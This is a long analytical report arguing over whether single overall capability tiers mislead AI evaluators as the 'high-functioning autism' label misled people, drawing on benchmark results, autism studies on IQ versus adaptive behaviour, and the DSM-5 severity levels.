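# Overall capability tiers for AI systems and the lesson of the "high-functioning" autism label

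## The question, the terms and the argument from autism

Companies, independent testers and government institutes often sum up an AI system's abilities in one score, rank or level. A single figure leaves a good deal out, because these systems do better than most people at some tasks and worse at others. Clinicians and researchers had a similar problem with "high-functioning autism", a single label that, critics argue, misled others about what a person could do. This history raises the questions of whether an overall score misleads AI evaluators in the same way, and whether separate ratings for separate abilities should replace it.

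Two results from November 2026 illustrate the unevenness. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. It had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Alpöge found the proof working with Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it, Lean's users certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog.

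Eleven days before the proof, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model met a professional standard on only 41.3% of the freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 real work projects, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a human professional more than 11.5 hours. The AI system receives the client's brief and files and produces finished work. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's work and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 the top score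 was 16.1%, achieved by an earlier Fable model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. So any account of what these systems cannot do goes out of date within months.

The contrast between the proof and the freelance work is real, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Claude is a family of models, and the results may come from different ones. A professional mathematician worked with Claude on the proof, while the systems in the Remote Labor Index work from a written brief without a human partner. The freelance standard is also high. Each project compares the system with a specialist in that line of work, and the projects span 23 categories, so probably no single human could reach 41.3% either. Still, someone who knew only about the proof would have had little basis for guessing the freelance result. Williams raises the more general possibility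 that AI models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Benchmarks, profiles and tiers

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. Anthropic published results for Fable 5.2 on more than a dozen benchmarks, alongside results for its own Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Five of these benchmarks serve as examples.

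| Area (benchmark) | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 73.4% | 64.4% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% | none given |

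Each column is a capability profile, which is one system's results in several domains, listed separately. A single cell can serve as a per-domain rating, which is a score or level for one area of ability, such as "high" for biology. One system's lead over another varies a lot from row to row. Fable 5.2 scores nearly twice as high as Opus 5.5 on freelance projects, but it is barely ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at reading charts and is behind it on business workflows.

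An overall tier is one score, rank or level for the whole system. In a typical example, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the model 65 points on the company's Intelligence Index and ranks it first among 74 models. Artificial Analysis (2026) computes the index from benchmarks in four equally weighted areas. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model than the one in the table, ranks second, but it beats Fable 5.2 at building interactive 3D scenes, in a robotics test (79 points to 75) and in scientific research tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A laboratory that chose its research assistant by overall rank would pass over the model that scored higher on the research benchmark. Artificial Analysis publishes the separate results as well as the rank, and much of the argument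 below depends on whether most readers look at them.

### Autism, IQ and adaptive behaviour

Autism is a developmental condition that begins in early childhood. Autistic people communicate and relate to others differently from most people, and may have intense interests, a strong need for routine, or unusual reactions to sound, touch and other sensations. The support they need ranges from very little to help around the clock.

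IQ (intelligence quotient) is a score from a set of tests of abilities such as reasoning, vocabulary and memory. Test makers scale it so that the population average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Adaptive behaviour is what a person does in daily life, such as dressing, talking with others and travelling alone. Clinicians often measure it by interviewing a parent or carer. The common instruments use the same scale as IQ, so the two scores can be compared.

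"High-functioning autism" is an informal label for autism without intellectual disability, which usually means an IQ above 70. It was never an official diagnosis. The word "functioning" suggests how well someone manages daily life, but the dividing line is an IQ score, and this mismatch matters for the argument.

### The argument in four premises

The case against overall tiers for AI systems, put in its full form, goes like this:

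1. The "high-functioning" label led people to false conclusions about the rest of a person's profile.
2. Separate ratings corrected this.
3. Overall tiers for AI systems lead evaluators to false conclusions in the same way.
4. No difference between the two cases breaks the parallel.

Therefore, per-domain ratings should replace the overall tier.

This report compares two ways of describing abilities, the "high-functioning" label for autistic people and the overall capability tier for AI systems. The comparison does not imply that autistic people resemble machines or that AI systems have anything like autism. The same argument could apply to hospitals that inspectors grade with a single word. The stakes differ, since a label for a person can determine what help they get and how others treat them, whereas a tier for an AI system mostly affects which system people buy, what they trust it with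 and what precautions they take.

Premise 1 contains two claims, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other. The first is that inferring daily functioning from the label is unreliable. *The misnomer of 'high functioning autism'* (2020), a study of 2,225 autistic children and teenagers in Western Australia, supports this directly. IQ only weakly predicted adaptive behaviour, and among those without intellectual disability, the group the label covers, adaptive behaviour scores fell significantly below IQ. The second claim is that people actually made this inference. The paper describes the term as having become synonymous with an expectation of better skills and outcomes, but children's test scores can't establish what teachers or officials believed when they heard the label, so this claim needs separate evidence.

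Premise 3 has the same two parts, and the gap between them is easier to overlook here. It is easy to show that AI systems have uneven profiles, as the table above does, but it doesn't follow that evaluators who see an overall tier form false beliefs. They might treat the tier as a rough guide and look up the details when a decision depends on them. Concluding that the score misleads just because the profile is uneven leaves out the claim about what evaluators believe, which is the claim the autism case is supposed to illuminate.

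The remedy depends on premise 2. In 2013 the DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, introduced severity levels from 1 to 3, which clinicians give separately for social communication and for restricted, repetitive behaviour. AI evaluators have a precedent to follow if those ratings gave people a truer picture. But if people merged the ratings into a new overall label, the precedent is evidence against the remedy, because the new format would have done little to change how people read it.

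Premise 4 is the easiest to challenge, because a single relevant difference is enough to defeat it. An obvious candidate is that testers can run an AI system many times on the exact task they care about, which no clinician can do with a child. When testers can easily measure an ability directly, they have less need to infer it from another.

Even if all four premises hold, they only support giving evaluators per-domain ratings. They don't rule out publishing an overall tier beside those ratings, as Artificial Analysis does. The conclusion that the ratings should replace the tier also depends on the claim that a tier still misleads people who can see the separate ratings.

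### Averages and proxies

The argument relies heavily on the phrase "in the same way" in premise 3, because a summary can fail in two different ways. It can average several measured abilities and hide the differences between them, or it can use one measured ability as a proxy for others that nobody measured.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, give a worked example that shows the averaging problem well. These researchers at Google DeepMind study jaggedness, which is how far an AI system's strengths and weaknesses depart from the usual human pattern. Raw percentages can't reveal it, since a score of 74% on one benchmark and 41% on another may only mean that the second benchmark is harder. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the system with people on each task:

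$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the system's score, $\mu$ is the human average, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely human scores spread around that average. (They also cap $z$, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't swamp the rest.)

Their example uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. On a mathematics competition it scored 13.20, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which gives $z = 1.99$. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so $z = -1.02$. The average of the two is about 0.49. Someone who saw only that average would think the model was modestly better than people, when it was far better at one task and clearly worse at the other. The average is even harder to interpret because the human group for the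 mathematics test consists of experts, so the two $z$ values compare the model with different kinds of people. Morris and colleagues use the figures to illustrate the method, and two tasks are too few to sum up a model.

Newer systems provide similar examples. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering. The 41.3% figure from the Remote Labor Index is also an average. Mazeika and colleagues found that the 2025 systems' few successes were mostly in audio work, image making, writing and data retrieval. Many failures were in projects such as architecture and games, where the system has to check its work by eye.

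In all these cases the missing information exists. Someone tested software engineering separately, and anyone with access to the breakdown can recover the weakness.

The label "high-functioning autism" fails mainly because it uses IQ as a proxy for functional abilities, and a proxy can't be broken down into the abilities it represents. A clinician who knows that a child has an IQ of 105 has learned nothing directly about whether the child can get dressed or take a bus. Splitting the IQ score into its parts wouldn't help, because none of them measures either skill. The Australian study describes IQ alone as an "imprecise proxy" for functional abilities.

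AI scores can also fail as proxies. The research group Epoch AI, which publishes an overall index of AI capabilities, tried six models on real tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two models at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An employer who took a top rank to mean "ready to do this job" would have treated the tested abilities as evidence of untested ones. Mazeika and colleagues warn of the same risk with their own benchmark, which leaves out work that involves talking with a client or managing a team. A system could pass every project in it and still do worse than people at those jobs.

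This affects the conclusion because the two failures need different fixes. Publishing per-domain ratings fixes the problem of an average hiding a weak spot, but it fixes the problem of a proxy only if someone also measures the missing ability. So if the harm in the autism case came mostly from a proxy, examples of AI averages that hide a weak spot support premise 3 less than they seem to.

Per-domain ratings can also fail in both ways. Anthropic lists two benchmarks under the heading "knowledge work", the Remote Labor Index and AA-Briefcase. Fable 5.2 has almost double the score of Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, but Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead on one of the two AA-Briefcase measures, 1800 points to 1785. A single rating for "knowledge work" would have to blend these results or use one benchmark to represent both.

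## What the "high-functioning" label said and where it went wrong

Researchers first used the "high-functioning" label to sort the people in their studies. Leo Kanner, the psychiatrist whose 1943 paper established autism as a distinct condition, described eleven children, all with normal intelligence. *Knowledge of self and others in high-functioning autism* (Mavropoulou, 1995), a doctoral thesis that traces the early definitions, reports that by 1967 researchers put the share of autistic people who also had an intellectual disability at about three quarters. A participant's difficulty with a task might come from either condition, so researchers who wanted to study autism on its own needed a group without intellectual disability.

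The dividing line came from a 1976 study by Lawrence Bartak and Michael Rutter, who found that autistic children who scored above 70 on the non-verbal part of an intelligence test (their performance IQ) had a different pattern of behaviour and skills from those who scored below 70. Other researchers adopted the cut-off. According to Mavropoulou, participants counted as high-functioning if they had a performance IQ above 70 or a full IQ above 60 to 65.

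An IQ of 70 is a low threshold for the word "high", since it lies two standard deviations below the average and about 98% of the general population score above it. Wolff, Stroth and colleagues (2022), in *Autism Spectrum Disorder and IQ*, stress that the term doesn't mean an above-average IQ. It made some sense as a comparison, because most autistic people known to researchers at the time scored lower. Then clinicians broadened the diagnosis, and over fifty years the reported share of autistic people with an intellectual disability fell from about 70% to about 30%. In one large study that Wolff and colleagues cite, 31% of autistic children had an IQ in the range of intellectual disability, 25% scored from 71 to 85, and 44% scored higher. The label had once applied to a minority of autistic people, but it came to cover most of them, including many with an IQ well below average.

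In 1992 the psychiatrist Luke Tsai was already asking whether an IQ criterion was enough, or whether the definition also needed criteria for social and communication skills. The research literature of the time described a group that did not manage easily. In Mavropoulou's profile, high-functioning adults might hold a job with a fixed routine and little social contact, but they needed "continuous supervision and counselling" to cope with social life.

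Outside research, the term lost these qualifications. In Scimex's *Labelling autistic kids as 'high functioning'*, Gail Alvares, who led the Australian study of 2,225 children, says the term "crept into everyday use" and came to imply that a person manages perfectly well. Much of that implication probably comes from the word "functioning" itself.

The label was never an official diagnosis, so no edition of the DSM dropped it, and no committee could redefine or retire it. People who think the DSM dropped it may be confusing it with Asperger's disorder, an overlapping official diagnosis that the DSM-5 removed in 2013. Some researchers still use the label. The 2023 paper *Intelligence profiles and adaptive behaviors of high-functioning autism spectrum disorder* defines the group by a full IQ of 70 or more.

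### How far daily skills fall below IQ

In *The misnomer of 'high functioning autism'*, Alvares and her colleagues tested what the label had come to imply, using a Western Australian register that records children at the time of their autism diagnosis. The 2,225 participants were aged 1 to 18; 1,041 had an intellectual disability and 1,184 did not. The researchers compared each child's IQ with their scores on the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, which cover communication, social skills and daily living. The Vineland uses the same scale as IQ, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

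*Large study supports discarding the term 'high-functioning autism'* (Singh Chawla, 2019) reports that autistic children without intellectual disability scored on average 28 points lower on the Vineland than on IQ. For those with intellectual disability, the gap was 4.5 points. A 28-point gap is nearly two standard deviations, so a child with that gap and an IQ of 100 would score 72 on the Vineland, lower than about 97% of children of the same age. IQ was only a weak predictor of Vineland scores, and the gap was large at every age of diagnosis.

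Two features of the data probably exaggerate the contrast. Clinicians are supposed to diagnose intellectual disability only when IQ and adaptive behaviour are both low, so the two scores were bound to be fairly close in that group. The register also contains only children whose difficulties had led to a diagnosis, so autistic children with high IQs who coped well at home and at school were less likely to be on it. The average gap for all autistic children without intellectual disability, diagnosed or not, may therefore be smaller than 28 points. But people mostly used the label for children who had a diagnosis, and it was a poor guide for those children.

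A European study of older people, *Investigating the factors underlying adaptive functioning in autism* (Tillmann, San José Cáceres and colleagues, 2019), found a stronger link with IQ. Among 417 autistic people aged 6 to 31, the correlations between IQ and the Vineland scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.53. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in Vineland scores that IQ accounted for, roughly 14% to 28%. A link of that size is useful for describing a population but is a weak basis for judging one person. In 71% of participants, the overall Vineland score was at least 15 points below IQ, a gap that the test's manual treats as clinically important.

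Extra IQ points also seemed to make less difference to daily living skills at the upper end of the scale. Among participants without intellectual disability, children aged 6 to 11 had an average Vineland score of 78, while adults averaged 67. These were different people at a single point in time, so we can't conclude from the figures that anyone fell behind with age. But the typical adult in this sample whom the label would cover had daily skills about two standard deviations below the average for their age.

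The evidence most favourable to IQ comes from *Using Adaptive Behavior Scores to Convey Level of Functioning* (Furnier, Ellis Weismer and colleagues, 2023), which studied 1,458 autistic children aged two to five in six American states. The sample included children without an earlier diagnosis, so it depended less on who had already sought help. The researchers used the Mullen Scales of Early Learning, which suit young children, instead of a conventional IQ test. The Mullen score accounted for 51% of the variation in overall adaptive behaviour, beyond what family background explained.

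Most of that predictive power disappeared among the children researchers would call high-functioning. Within that group, the cognitive score accounted for 13.4% of the variation in communication and only 1.2% of the variation in socialisation, the Vineland's term for social skills. Some drop is inevitable because correlations weaken when everyone in a group has a similar score. Even so, a teacher given a child's exact score instead of the "high-functioning" label would have learned almost nothing more about how the child got on with other people.

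Furnier and colleagues also counted how often the labels would mislead, and their results complicate the usual account. They set the threshold for a significant delay at two standard deviations below average.

| Group by cognitive score | Finding on the Vineland | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Above 70 ("high-functioning") | significant delay overall | 9.0% |
| Above 70 ("high-functioning") | significant delay in socialisation | 22.2% |
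| 70 or below ("low-functioning") | no significant delay overall | 39.7% |

By this count, "low-functioning" was wrong much more often than "high-functioning". But the two-standard-deviation threshold is strict, and the children above 70 still had an average overall score more than one standard deviation below that of other children. The Mullen test may also have underestimated some children's ability, especially if their language was delayed. When Furnier and colleagues used only its visual section, the share of children with a low cognitive score fell from 63.7% to 49.5%. So some of the apparent errors in the "low-functioning" group may come from the cognitive test.

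Together, the three studies support the first half of premise 1, that nobody can safely infer a person's daily functioning from the label. They also confirm that the main fault was using a proxy, with averaging playing a smaller part. Wolff and colleagues note that autistic people often score low on processing speed and high on visual and spatial reasoning, a difference that a total IQ score hides.

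Choosing a better single measure wouldn't have been enough. If clinicians had defined "high-functioning" by the overall Vineland score, the label would have described actual functioning, but as an average that could hide a delay in one area. In the American study, 9.0% of the children with an IQ above 70 had a significant delay overall, while 22.2% had one in socialisation. More than half of the children with a significant social delay would therefore have been classed as having no significant delay.

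IQ may have kept its role partly because IQ scores were more often available than adaptive scores. In *Trends Over Time in the Prevalence of Autism by Adaptive and Intellectual Functioning Levels*, a 2025 American study, adaptive scores were missing for 34.5% of autistic children and IQ scores for 15.7%.

### Support refused and abilities overlooked

The second half of premise 1 is that people actually drew the false conclusion. The clearest official evidence is from England, in a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Tuesday 7th December 2010* (2010). A member complained that people with an IQ over 70 were not getting the care assessments they were entitled to, and said that social services in most of the country had ignored years of government circulars on the matter. Earl Howe, replying for the government, said that existing guidance already barred councils from denying an assessment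 because of a person's IQ, and promised to repeat this "very clearly".

The statutory guidance that followed barred councils and health bodies from refusing an assessment because of IQ alone, as Local Government Lawyer's *Burstow issues statutory guidance on autism for councils and NHS bodies* reports. Ten years after the debate, the charity Autism West Midlands' guide *Community care assessments* (2020) still explained the rule and specifically mentioned people with "high functioning autism".

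Ministers probably would not have repeated the rule if councils had been following it. It is less certain what the officials believed. A council might have reserved a service for people with intellectual disability to save money, without anyone thinking that all other autistic people coped well. The harm to the person refused is the same either way, but only a mistaken belief about that person fits premise 1.

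Accounts from families and researchers are more direct evidence of the belief. In *'I'm not just being difficult . . . I'm finding it difficult'*, an interview study of autistic parents, a mother identified as Elaine describes professionals who call a child high-functioning and then "totally disrespect his needs". Alvares gives the example of someone arguing that a child can attend a mainstream school without support, when the child struggles to follow instructions, take notes or handle a change of routine. Andrew Whitehouse, another researcher on the Australian study, told Singh Chawla that policymakers had used the term to decide who received services or funding instead of assessing individual needs. Alvares and Whitehouse were campaigning against the label. Together, the accounts make it very likely that people made the false inference and refused help because of it, but without a count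 of cases they can't establish how common this was.

The "low functioning" label does a different kind of harm. According to *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis*, other people often fail to acknowledge the strengths of those given this label and restrict what they can access. In the American figures, 39.7% of children with low cognitive scores had no significant delay in daily skills overall, which suggests how many children this could affect.

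A Canadian respondent to the international survey in *Autism-related language preferences of English-speaking individuals across the globe* describes both errors within one family. The respondent expects to count as "high" and a 28-year-old autistic brother as "low". Yet the brother has held a job and enjoys company, while the respondent has never been able to work and panics in social situations. The respondent could drive, however, and the brother can't. Neither sibling is ahead in everything, so any single ranking of the two would be misleading.

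Autistic people in the same survey also objected that a person's functioning changes with time and circumstances. Someone may manage well at home and badly in a noisy office, or well one month and badly the next. Rating each area of life separately wouldn't solve this if the ratings went years without being updated.

### The case for keeping a label

Wolff and colleagues describe a consensus that people with an IQ above 70 tend to have better outcomes in life. *The adult outcome of children referred for autism* followed children into adulthood and found that their IQ at age two helped to predict the kind of adult life they would have.

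These findings mostly concern differences across the whole range of IQ. The link is weaker above an IQ of 70, at least for the daily skills that Furnier and colleagues measured in young children. In the follow-up study, some groups of adults had fairly similar IQs but varied almost as much in emotional health as the entire cohort. A planner could reasonably use IQ to help estimate how many people in a region will need round-the-clock care, but it would be much less help in deciding whether a particular student with an IQ of 95 can travel to college alone.

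Researchers also need to describe their participants. Many studies exclude people with an IQ below 70, and readers must know this before applying the results to other people. The neuroscientist Anthony Hannan, responding to the Australian study, suggested the phrase "autism without intellectual disability", which conveys this without implying anything about daily life. According to The Kids Research Institute Australia's *'High functioning autism' language outdated, harmful*, Alvares has heard scientists and clinicians start to say the old term, then correct themselves and use a phrase like Hannan's. The 2025 prevalence study goes further and records IQ and adaptive behaviour separately.

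Patients, families and some schools still find "Asperger syndrome" useful for what it quickly tells others. *The Michigan Autism Spectrum Questionnaire* argues that distinguishing it from other autism also helps clinicians choose treatment. That argument supports subtypes with a clinical basis, but it doesn't justify a cut-off at an IQ of 70.

A more serious worry is that without such labels, the people with the greatest needs are overlooked within a very broad diagnosis. For this reason, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* proposed the term "profound autism" for people who need access to a carer 24 hours a day and can't look after their own basic daily needs. This definition avoids the old mistake because it describes the support a person needs rather than a test score, which may not match that need.

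*Autistic Perspectives on the Future of Clinical Autism Research*, written by a group of autistic authors, rejects the proposal nonetheless. It argues that the term would give a carer or a service too little to act on, because high support needs arise from many combinations of characteristics and health problems, and often fluctuate. The group would prefer a brief description of the person.

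## The two severity ratings in DSM-5 and how they have worked

Premise 2 is that separate ratings corrected the false conclusions people drew from "high-functioning". The DSM-5 is the closest thing to a trial of that idea. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association (APA) removed diagnoses that people had come to use as an informal ranking of autistic people, and asked clinicians to give two severity ratings instead.

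### Why three diagnoses became one

The previous edition, DSM-IV (1994), divided autism among several diagnoses, mainly autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder (for people without a significant early delay in language or thinking) and "pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified" (PDD-NOS). PDD-NOS covered conditions that resembled autism but didn't meet all the criteria. The manual set no threshold for it, and according to *The Diagnosis of "Pervasive Developmental Disorder Not Otherwise Specified"*, clinicians used it in four ways: for people with too few symptoms, unusual symptoms, the wrong pattern of symptoms, or symptoms that began at the wrong age.

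*A multisite study of the clinical diagnosis of different autism spectrum disorders* (Lord, Petkova and colleagues, 2012) tested whether expert clinics applied the three diagnoses consistently. It covered 2,102 participants, aged 4 to 18, at 12 university-based autism services that all used the same standard instruments. Scores on those instruments had a similar spread at every site, but the diagnoses differed. The clinics gave different weight to verbal IQ, language level and core autistic features, and they used different cut-offs. Whether a child was diagnosed with autistic disorder or Asperger's disorder therefore depended partly on which clinic the family attended. These were well-trained research centres, so ordinary clinics were probably no more consistent.

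*Lobbying Autism's Diagnostic Revision in the DSM-5* (Kapp and Ne'eman, 2020) is a first-hand account of the revision. Kapp and Ne'eman lobbied the committee of researchers responsible for the autism criteria on behalf of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), an organisation run by and for autistic people. They write that many people received more than one of the three diagnoses over a lifetime, because clinicians had come to use them as a proxy for how well someone was doing. The committee compared separating the diagnoses to trying to "cleave meatloaf at the joints". Some laws and insurers also offered services to people with one diagnosis and refused them to people with another, even when their needs were comparable. So the official diagnoses had much the same fault as the "high-functioning" label.

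The merger had drawbacks. Kapp and Ne'eman cite studies in which the new criteria excluded between 4% and somewhat over 10% of children who had qualified under the old ones, and a much larger share of those with PDD-NOS. The merger also left clinicians with one diagnosis for people whose lives had little in common. Catherine Lord, who served on the committee and led the 12-site study, said in The Transmitter's *Debate remains over changes in DSM-5 a decade on* that autism now has to "describe an incredible range". With the old categories gone, the manual needed another way to record how autistic people differ.

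### Two ratings and a warning

Lord and colleagues had recommended describing the degree of each person's social difficulties and repetitive behaviour, along with their language and cognitive abilities. The APA was moving towards describing conditions by degree throughout the manual, and required a severity scale for every diagnosis.

ASAN opposed the scale because it feared that clinicians would treat a lower severity rating as a goal and train autistic people to look less autistic. Early drafts counted "fixated interests" and repetitive movements towards severity, although many autistic people enjoy both. At a meeting in November 2011, two committee members told Ne'eman that they shared his concerns but that the APA was requiring everyone to include a scale. Kapp and Ne'eman, who give this account, had an obvious interest in it, but Lord has also said that the APA told the committee to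 include the levels.

The committee kept the scale but redefined its levels by how much support a person needs, so that someone who copes well because of support wouldn't lose it. Susan Swedo, who chaired the committee, repeated Ne'eman's example of a person who walks well with a crutch but still needs it. The committee also removed fixated interests from the scale and added a warning that the levels "should not be used to determine eligibility for and provision of services".

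The descriptions of the three levels in each of the two areas, which Autism Speaks' *ASD levels of severity* reprints in full, come down to this:

| Level | Social communication | Restricted, repetitive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "requiring support" | Noticeable difficulties without support; for example, the person speaks in full sentences but conversations break down | Inflexibility interferes significantly in at least one setting; switching activities and planning are hard |
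| 2, "requiring substantial support" | Marked difficulties even with support; for example, simple sentences and conversation only about narrow interests | A casual observer would notice the inflexibility or repetition, and it interferes in a variety of settings |
| 3, "requiring very substantial support" | Severe difficulties; for example, few intelligible words and few attempts to start an interaction | Extreme difficulty coping with change; the behaviour markedly interferes in every area of life |

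Maya, an invented 19-year-old student, speaks fluently and wants friends, but her conversations falter and other students find her approaches odd. That fits Level 1 for social communication. A cancelled class or a closed road upsets her for hours, whether she is at home, at college or in a shop, and she can't turn to anything else until the distress passes. That fits at least Level 2 for restricted, repetitive behaviour. Her college could use the two ratings to plan support, such as warning her early about timetable changes, but the label "high-functioning" would not have shown that she needed it.

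Still, the college could not learn from either rating whether Maya can cook, wash her clothes or manage money. The levels cover daily life only indirectly, through phrases about support and interference, and daily living skills have no separate level. Alvares and her colleagues showed that the gap between IQ and everyday functioning was the main thing the "high-functioning" label concealed. Kapp and Ne'eman report that the DSM-5 committee did add text about uneven skills and about adaptive behaviour that often falls below IQ. But that text is in the manual's discussion of autism, and neither rating shows whether it applies to a particular person.

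The descriptions are also loose. They give examples but no scoring method or test for settling doubtful cases. Lord calls the levels "almost tautological", presumably because a person at the level "requiring support" is a person who requires support. The APA put the levels into use with little evidence about how they would work in practice. *Levels of autism severity in diagnostic manual track with intelligence* (Dance, 2018) reports that the first study of how clinicians used them appeared in 2018, five years after the manual.

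The DSM-5 also dropped a much broader summary score, the Global Assessment of Functioning, which clinicians using the DSM-IV could give any patient, whatever the diagnosis. The scale ran to 100 and covered both symptoms and functioning, and if the two differed, the clinician reported the worse one. A score of 45 could therefore belong to someone with serious symptoms who held down a job, or to someone with mild symptoms who couldn't. According to its introduction, the DSM-5 dropped the scale mainly because it was conceptually unclear, mixing symptoms, suicide risk and disability, and because its measurement properties in routine practice were questionable. As a possible replacement, the manual included a World Health Organization questionnaire that scores six areas of life separately, such as self-care and getting around, though it also produces a total.

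The objection that a single rating mixes different things is a reason to use separate ratings. The objection that a rating may be poorly measured applies to separate ratings too, and it turned out to apply to the autism levels.

### What clinicians did with the levels

Many clinicians left the severity ratings out of their records. *Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Severity Levels* (Russell and colleagues, 2026) examined records from 2018 and 2020 for 15,450 American children, aged four or eight, with an autism diagnosis. Only 40.4% of the records contained any severity level. The share ranged from 4.8% at one site to 73.2% at another, which suggests that local habit strongly influenced whether clinicians recorded one.

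Some levels may be missing because the ratings were new. An eight-year-old in the 2018 data was born around 2010 and might have been diagnosed before DSM-5 came out. Records from 2020 contained levels more often than those from 2018, so the practice may have been spreading. But levels were also missing more often for Black children and from records that lacked information about intellectual disability. A separate rating would have been most useful for the children whose records lacked that information.

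When clinicians did record a level, they often recorded only one, and for more than a third of the children with a level, they didn't name the domain. If Maya's file listed only "Level 2", a teacher couldn't tell that the number described her trouble with change and not her speech. In some files the shorthand may be harmless because the child is at Level 2 in both areas. In the others, the clinician has merged two ratings by some unstated rule, perhaps taking the higher one or perhaps going by a general impression.

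The levels children received also varied by state. Among children with a rating for social communication, 53.8% of those in Arkansas were at Level 3, compared with 25.5% of those in California. In Arizona, 8.0% of the rated children were at Level 1, compared with 39.5% in Utah. After Russell and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, race and ethnicity, intellectual disability and year, children in California were still about 40% less likely than those in Arkansas to be at Level 3.

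This looks much like the problem that Lord and colleagues found in the old diagnoses, which the merger was supposed to solve. The evidence is weaker here, though. Lord and colleagues had test scores showing that the children at different sites were similar, whereas the children in Arkansas and California may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. For instance, clinicians in a state with few clinics might diagnose mainly the children with the most obvious needs.

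A more direct check is to show several clinicians the same person. In *An exploratory study of the diagnostic reliability for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Taylor, Eapen and colleagues (2017) asked 27 Australian health professionals to each watch two of nine recorded assessments and judge how far the person met the DSM-5 criteria. Only three of the nine recordings received the same diagnosis from everyone who watched them. Only 24% of the professionals reached good or excellent agreement with the original assessment.

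Those figures are about whether a person is autistic, not which level applies. Assessing someone from a recording is also harder than assessing them in person, with a parent there to describe their history. Even so, choosing a level requires a finer judgement than making the diagnosis, and the manual gives less guidance on it. Clinicians therefore probably do not agree more closely about levels than about the diagnosis.

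### How far the levels still follow IQ

The most awkward evidence for premise 2 comes from Mazurek, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *New DSM-5 Severity Level Ratings for Autism Spectrum Disorder*. They studied 248 autistic children and teenagers at six specialist centres. Clinicians gave each child both DSM-5 ratings, an IQ test and the ADOS-2, a structured session in which the clinician observes how the child plays, talks and responds. If the levels measure what they are meant to, they should follow the ADOS-2 scores fairly closely. The correlations were:

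| | Level for social communication | Level for restricted, repetitive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | −0.61 | −0.47 |
| Age | −0.51 | −0.43 |
| Matching ADOS-2 score | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The minus signs mean that younger children and children with lower IQs tended to get higher levels. Both ratings correlated more strongly with IQ than with the autistic behaviour the clinicians observed. Based on the squared correlations, IQ accounts for roughly 37% of the variation in the social communication rating, and the ADOS-2 score accounts for about 5%.

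Mazurek took a fairly positive view of the results when talking to Dance. The levels rose with ADOS-2 scores and had no link with irritability or hyperactivity, so clinicians weren't simply giving high ratings to children with difficult behaviour. One also wouldn't expect the levels, which rate support needs, to match ADOS-2 severity scores closely, because researchers scale those scores to allow for a child's age and language, which removes much of what IQ would otherwise predict. And a child with an intellectual disability may well need more support with communication.

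However, clinicians following the manual already state separately whether a person has an intellectual impairment. If they also count it towards both severity levels, the three entries overlap. Mazurek told Dance that clinicians weren't sure whether to take intelligence into account, and that the finding might mean many were doing so.

The pattern was similar in the records that Russell and colleagues studied, where 46.6% of the children with an intellectual disability were at Level 3 for social communication, compared with 17.8% of those without one. A rating that relies on IQ will tend to assign Level 1 to the children whom "high-functioning" misdescribed, and readers may be no better informed than before.

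The two ratings seem to carry some separate information. In Mazurek's sample, 26% of the children were at Level 1 in both areas and 15% were at Level 3 in both. So at least 41% had matching ratings, and the true share is higher because some children must have been at Level 2 in both. The ratings differed for up to 59% of the children, and a file that lists only one level doesn't show that difference.

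Researchers have made little use of the levels either, according to *Autism, intelligence, language, and adaptive behavior, disentangling a complex relationship*, a 2024 study of young autistic children. The study notes that ten years after the DSM-5 there was still no standard method for assigning the levels, and that clinicians often used them "idiosyncratically".

### "Level 1 autism"

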